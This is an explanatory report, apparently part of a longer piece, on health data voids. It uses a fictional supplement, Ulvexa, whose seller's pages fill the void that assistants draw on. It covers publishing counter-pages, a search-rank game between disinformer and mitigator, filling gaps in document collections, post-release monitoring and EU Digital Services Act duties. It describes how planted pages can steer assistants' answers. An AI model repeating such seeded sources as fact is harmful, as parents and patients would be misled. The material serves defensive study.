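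People with rare conditions would still see the warning often, because thin evidence is normal for their questions. They would also get most of the refusals, as niche questions did in the invented test of an approved list. Nobody seems to have measured how much this harms patients, but the decision rule gives some idea. If few local doctors know the disease, the harm of withholding a right answer might be 3 instead of 1, which raises the limit from 0.1 to 3 / 12 = 0.25. An assistant that kept the limit at 0.1 for everyone would refuse these patients too often.

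For a disorder with 300 known patients, the only page on anaesthesia might be a patient association's summary of four case reports. That is too little evidence for the assistant to call an anaesthetic safe or unsafe. It can still report that the association describes four cases, link to the page and suggest that the patient show it to the anaesthetist before the operation. If the assistant declined to answer, the patient would have nothing to show the anaesthetist.

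A rule that counts reliable sources might put the same stock warning above both the association's page and the Ulvexa shop, but the patient needs to know that the evidence consists of four cases, and the parent that it is an advertisement.

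## Filling the gaps and detecting new ones

A warning about Ulvexa does not answer the parent's question, because no independent page contains the answer. A poisons centre could publish such a page. Every search engine and assistant could then retrieve it, including those whose developers have done nothing about data voids.

### Publishing a page for the words people use

The first step is to notice searches that are becoming more common but return few reliable answers. Suppose searches for Ulvexa rise from five a week to 400 after the forum post, and there is still no reliable page that answers the question. A search company can see the rise in its logs. A poisons centre doesn't have those logs, but it can watch public search trends and note what callers ask. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* recommends that search companies work with reputable news organisations to fill voids in advance, and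 health agencies could do the same for medical ones. Search logs don't cover social media, where voids also occur. *Datavoidant* (2022), which describes a system for addressing political data voids on social media, cites research that found voids there early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when underrepresented communities were looking for health information.

Nobody can write a page for every gap, so the next step is to rank them by demand and likely harm. One way is to multiply weekly searches by the harm of a wrong answer. With the harm values used earlier, Ulvexa scores 400 × 9 = 3,600. A pillow said to cure snoring might score 2,000 × 1 = 2,000. A question about a child's dose of a rare medicine might score 50 × 99 = 4,950, which ranks it first even though it has the fewest searches.

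The page should answer the question in the words people use, so its title could be "Is Ulvexa safe for children?" The first sentence might be "We found no independent test of Ulvexa, so we can't confirm that it is safe for children." Below that, the poisons centre can list the ingredients on the label, what doctors know about each one for a child of a four-year-old's weight, what to do if a child has taken some, and the date of the review.

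Each passage also has to make sense by itself, because an assistant may retrieve only part of the page. *Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI through the Health Information Journey* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google search that one of the team made for a suitable diet when they had gallstones. The AI summary cited a Mayo Clinic article for a diet supposed to get rid of gallstones, but left out that the article debunked the diet as ineffective and risky. If the poisons centre quotes the seller's claim "gentle enough for toddlers", the centre's objection belongs in the same sentence.

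Search engines then have to find the page. The poisons centre should put it on its existing site, link to it from pages that are already indexed, and make sure the site doesn't block assistants' crawlers. None of the planted pages on new sites that search engines hadn't discovered reached an answer, and a good page on such a site probably wouldn't either.

Finally, a tester asks the assistants each question again, several times. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its verdict on a false claim in 17% of repeated prompts. The tester should also record how each answer treats the seller's pages. Among the answers in that audit that linked to Pravda sites without supporting the false claim, about a third presented the sites as part of a set of "conflicting reports". An answer that presents the poisons centre and the shop as conflicting sources is only a partial success.

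### Competing with the seller for rank

The seller can respond to the new page by publishing more. Mannino, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Data Void Exploits*, modelled this contest as a game between a "disinformer" and a "mitigator", who each add one page per turn. They score each side by adding up 1/rank for its pages in the search results. If the seller's three pages hold the top three places, the seller scores 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83. If a poisons centre's page then enters in first place, it scores 1, but the seller's pages, now in second to fourth, still total 1.08. With a second good page in third place, the mitigator leads by 1.33 to 0.95.

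The team used Wikipedia as a small stand-in for the web. They chose pairs of opposing subjects, such as rationalism and empiricism, and arbitrarily labelled one side the disinformer. They then created a void by removing the pages that linked to only one of the two main articles, and let the two sides put those pages back. A page's search score was the average of its PageRank and how well its text matched the keywords.

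Mannino and colleagues compared three strategies for choosing the next page. The random strategy picks any page, the greedy strategy picks the one with the highest PageRank, and the "multiobjective" strategy subtracts a page's cost from its search score. In the first half of the game, the greedy strategy outperformed the others 95% of the time, and the random strategy did so 3% of the time. The multiobjective strategy generally beat the random one but had less effect than the greedy one, and it cost less at first.

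The team assumed those costs rather than using real prices. It set the cost of a page at *e* raised to the power of its PageRank, which lies between 0 and 1, so the most influential page can cost at most 2.7 times as much as the least. The real difference between a blog post and a page on a national health service's site is surely larger. The formula also makes the multiobjective strategy choose the less influential of any two equally relevant pages, because cost rises faster than the search score. A different formula might have made this strategy look better or worse.

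In three of the four Wikipedia contests, the disinformer had the stronger set of pages and eventually won. A good strategy only extended the mitigator's early lead. This could still help with Ulvexa if most parents search in the weeks after the forum post.

The team also reconstructed the real case of Nellie Ohr, who was little known online until 2017, when conspiracy theorists began using her name to discredit the investigation into Donald Trump and Russia. Google results for her name took about two years to settle. When the researchers replayed the case with the greedy or multiobjective strategy, the debunking pages did better than they had in reality. The actual order in which those pages appeared worked about as well as a random order, probably because their publishers didn't coordinate.

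For Ulvexa, this suggests publishing first on the strongest site available and asking hospitals and pharmacists' organisations to link to the page. However, the simulation measured only search rank, not assistants' answers. Ranking well doesn't guarantee that an assistant will answer correctly, since GPT-4.1 often gave wrong answers even when it had a helpful page alongside a misleading one.

### Extending a collection of documents

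A developer whose assistant uses a closed collection can add the missing documents directly. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how to choose them for mindline.sg, Singapore's national mental health platform. They compared its 387 documents with 978 questions that people had posted to therapists on a related forum. GPT-4o assigned every document and question to one of 368 subtopics, and the team gave each subtopic a coverage score:

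gap = [ln(1 + posts) / ln(1 + posts on the busiest subtopic)] × [ln((total documents + 1) / (documents on the subtopic + 1))]^1.5

The first part rises with demand and the second with scarcity. Here are three invented subtopics in a collection of that size, where the busiest subtopic has 80 posts.

| Posts | Documents | Gap score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 5.9 |
| 40 | 20 | 4.2 |

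A subtopic with five posts and no documents therefore comes before one with 40 posts and 20 documents. The team averaged this score with a second one for whether the existing documents were useful. Self-critical thoughts and low self-worth was the worst served subtopic. Neither score accounts for harm, so a developer would have to add a measure of it for questions about suicide or medication.

Chan and colleagues then enlarged the collection in two ways, by filling the largest gaps and by adding documents at random. The table shows how many documents each approach needed to reach about 95% of the score of a reference collection with 8,027 documents.

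| Search method | Added by gap | Added at random | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic search | 1,230 | 2,954 | 58% |
| Search by section, then rerank | 288 | 1,560 | 82% |
| Search whole documents, then rerank | 288 | 1,230 | 77% |
| Rewrite the question, search, then rerank | 162 | 898 | 82% |

Improving the search saved as much work as improving the targeting. When documents were chosen by gap, switching from basic search to the last method cut the number of documents needed from 1,230 to 162. Forum users write informally, so rewriting their questions brings the wording closer to that of the documents. Developers should therefore try rewriting questions before paying anyone to write more documents.

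The savings are probably overstated. GPT-4o mini wrote nearly all the added documents, picked the best ones for the gap-based collections and graded the results, using the same scoring guide for both picking and grading. Documents in the random collections weren't picked this way, so those collections may have scored lower partly because of the grader's bias and not because they missed the gaps. No clinician checked the documents or the grades. Chan and colleagues treat the generated articles as a proof of concept and want qualified professionals to write the real ones. They also note that the forum's users are mostly young, so its posts would reveal few gaps on subjects such as grief or parenting.

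### Where publishing falls short

A page about Ulvexa could introduce the name to people who had never heard of it. In the Nellie Ohr case, pages on both sides rose in the results once debunking began. That alone doesn't show that debunking helped the conspiracy theory, because both sides can rise by pushing irrelevant pages down. Still, news coverage of a false claim can send more people to search for it, and the debunking pages ranked highest when searches peaked. The poisons centre can limit this risk by waiting until searches for the name are clearly rising, and by leaving the page for parents to find through search rather than announcing it in a press release.

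Agencies also publish more slowly than sellers, just as reliable sources are slow to cover breaking news. If 400 people a week search for Ulvexa and a full review takes six weeks, 2,400 searches will happen before the agency has a page on it. A short holding page published after two days would reduce that number to about 114. It could give the poisons centre's number and say that the review has started.

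Sellers can now also publish very cheaply. Each of Chan and colleagues' articles took 16 seconds to generate and cost $0.0007, so 10,000 would cost about $7. The Ulvexa seller could rename the product next month and create a new void. A page about the active ingredient would still be useful after the name change if the seller discloses the ingredient and the assistant searches for it.

Some health questions lack conclusive evidence. Chan and colleagues cite a Swedish inventory of more than 2,000 gaps in mental health research between 2005 and 2020, where no systematic review existed or the evidence was inconclusive. Publishers can tell readers that the answer is unknown, but finding it requires research. Pages that do this need a review date, because a new trial could make them wrong.

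### Watching the assistant after release

New data voids appear after testing ends, so developers have to keep looking for them. Scheduled retests should include a fixed set of questions, to show whether the assistant is changing, and new questions from recent searches. Developers should also retest whenever the model or the search system changes. If a bad page turns up in 10% of runs, five runs have only a 41% chance of catching it (1 − 0.9^5), so high-risk questions need more runs.

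The logs should include every page the assistant retrieved as well as those it cited. A developer can then set an alert for answers that come mostly from one new site, for example when more than half of an answer's statements match pages from a single owner whose site first appeared in the logs within the past 90 days. An answer that took four of its five statements from the Ulvexa seller's month-old pages would trigger this alert. A seller who buys an old web address would escape it.

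Most alerts will be false. Suppose 100 of 100,000 daily health answers rely on a bad new site, and the rule catches 80 of them but also flags 1% of the rest. That produces 999 false alerts, so about 7% of all alerts are real. Grouping alerts by site makes the work manageable, because a reviewer can judge the Ulvexa shop once instead of reading every answer based on it. Health agencies can also consider writing a new page for each confirmed case.

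User reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test, but a parent who believes a false answer has no reason to report it. Public databases have a similar gap. OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Dispense Inaccurate and Potentially Harmful Medical Advice* (2026), an entry in one such database, is based on published studies, not patient reports. Detailed logs also put privacy at risk. DeVerna and colleagues warn that companies may keep or sell what people reveal in health questions, or lose it in a breach. The alert only has to include the pages and their owners, so a developer can delete the conversation sooner.

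### Why the harm goes unseen

If a child becomes ill after taking Ulvexa, the doctor may record vomiting and never learn that an assistant recommended the supplement. DeVerna and colleagues argue that such effects are spread across many systems, are mixed up with people's own behaviour, and build up unnoticed in large populations. This makes them hard to attribute or regulate. Health agencies used to check a small set of advisories before release, but they can't check millions of answers. Rare harm is also hard to find by sampling. If one answer in 10,000 injures somebody, a researcher would have to follow up about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

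Checking the answers isn't enough either, because people may use them badly or ignore their own doubts. DeVerna and colleagues cite a controlled study in which language models alone reached 94.9% accuracy, while people using the same models reached 34.5%, no better than people without them. They also cite a survey in which 67.9% of ChatGPT users were sceptical of its health information, but 31% had changed medications based on its guidance.

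The paper proposes studies that follow people from their first search through to treatment and care at home. It also calls for evaluations that report results for different groups, since answers in languages other than English tend to be less accurate, and for rules that make someone accountable at each stage. These proposals are sensible but general, and the paper doesn't specify who should pay for the studies or be held responsible for a bad summary. A poisons centre could make a modest start by asking callers where they heard about a product.

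### Who has a legal duty to act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to public health. They must do so at least once a year, and before they launch features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must also reduce the risks they find and submit to independent audits.

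The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* describes it as the first generative AI service covered by these rules. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had about 159 million. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the added duties, so they don't yet bind it in early December 2026. Search Engine Journal notes that designation isn't a finding of wrongdoing, but later violations can bring fines of up to 6% of global annual revenue.

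It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine partly because it can search the web, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads this as covering the search function but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The designation more clearly covers an answer about Ulvexa based on a live search, but it may not cover the reply if the parent asks again and ChatGPT answers without searching.

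Google Search and Bing have had these duties since 2023. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports the Commission's view that the Act could cover AI models built into already designated services, which would include AI Overviews. A standalone assistant below the user threshold has no such duties, even if it answers the same questions.

The law doesn't mention data voids or require the monitoring described above, so a regulator would have to argue that the voids are part of a systemic risk to public health. A void around one supplement that a few hundred families look up probably wouldn't qualify, but a repeated failure across many treatments might. Advertising could strengthen the argument, since OpenAI has announced that it will open ChatGPT to advertisers across Europe, and Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the company's risk assessment to cover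 advertising. The Ulvexa seller might then be able to buy an ad beside the answer as well as supply the answer's sources.

The Act may help outside researchers most. Vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks and test whether a company's remedies work. Others, including nonprofit groups, can collect what is publicly accessible on the service. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is already using the process for vetted researchers to investigate whether AI Overviews harm news sites. A health researcher could likewise ask OpenAI for records of the pages ChatGPT retrieved, though nobody has yet tested whether the company would have to provide them. The Act places duties only on online services, so it does not require health agencies to publish the missing information.
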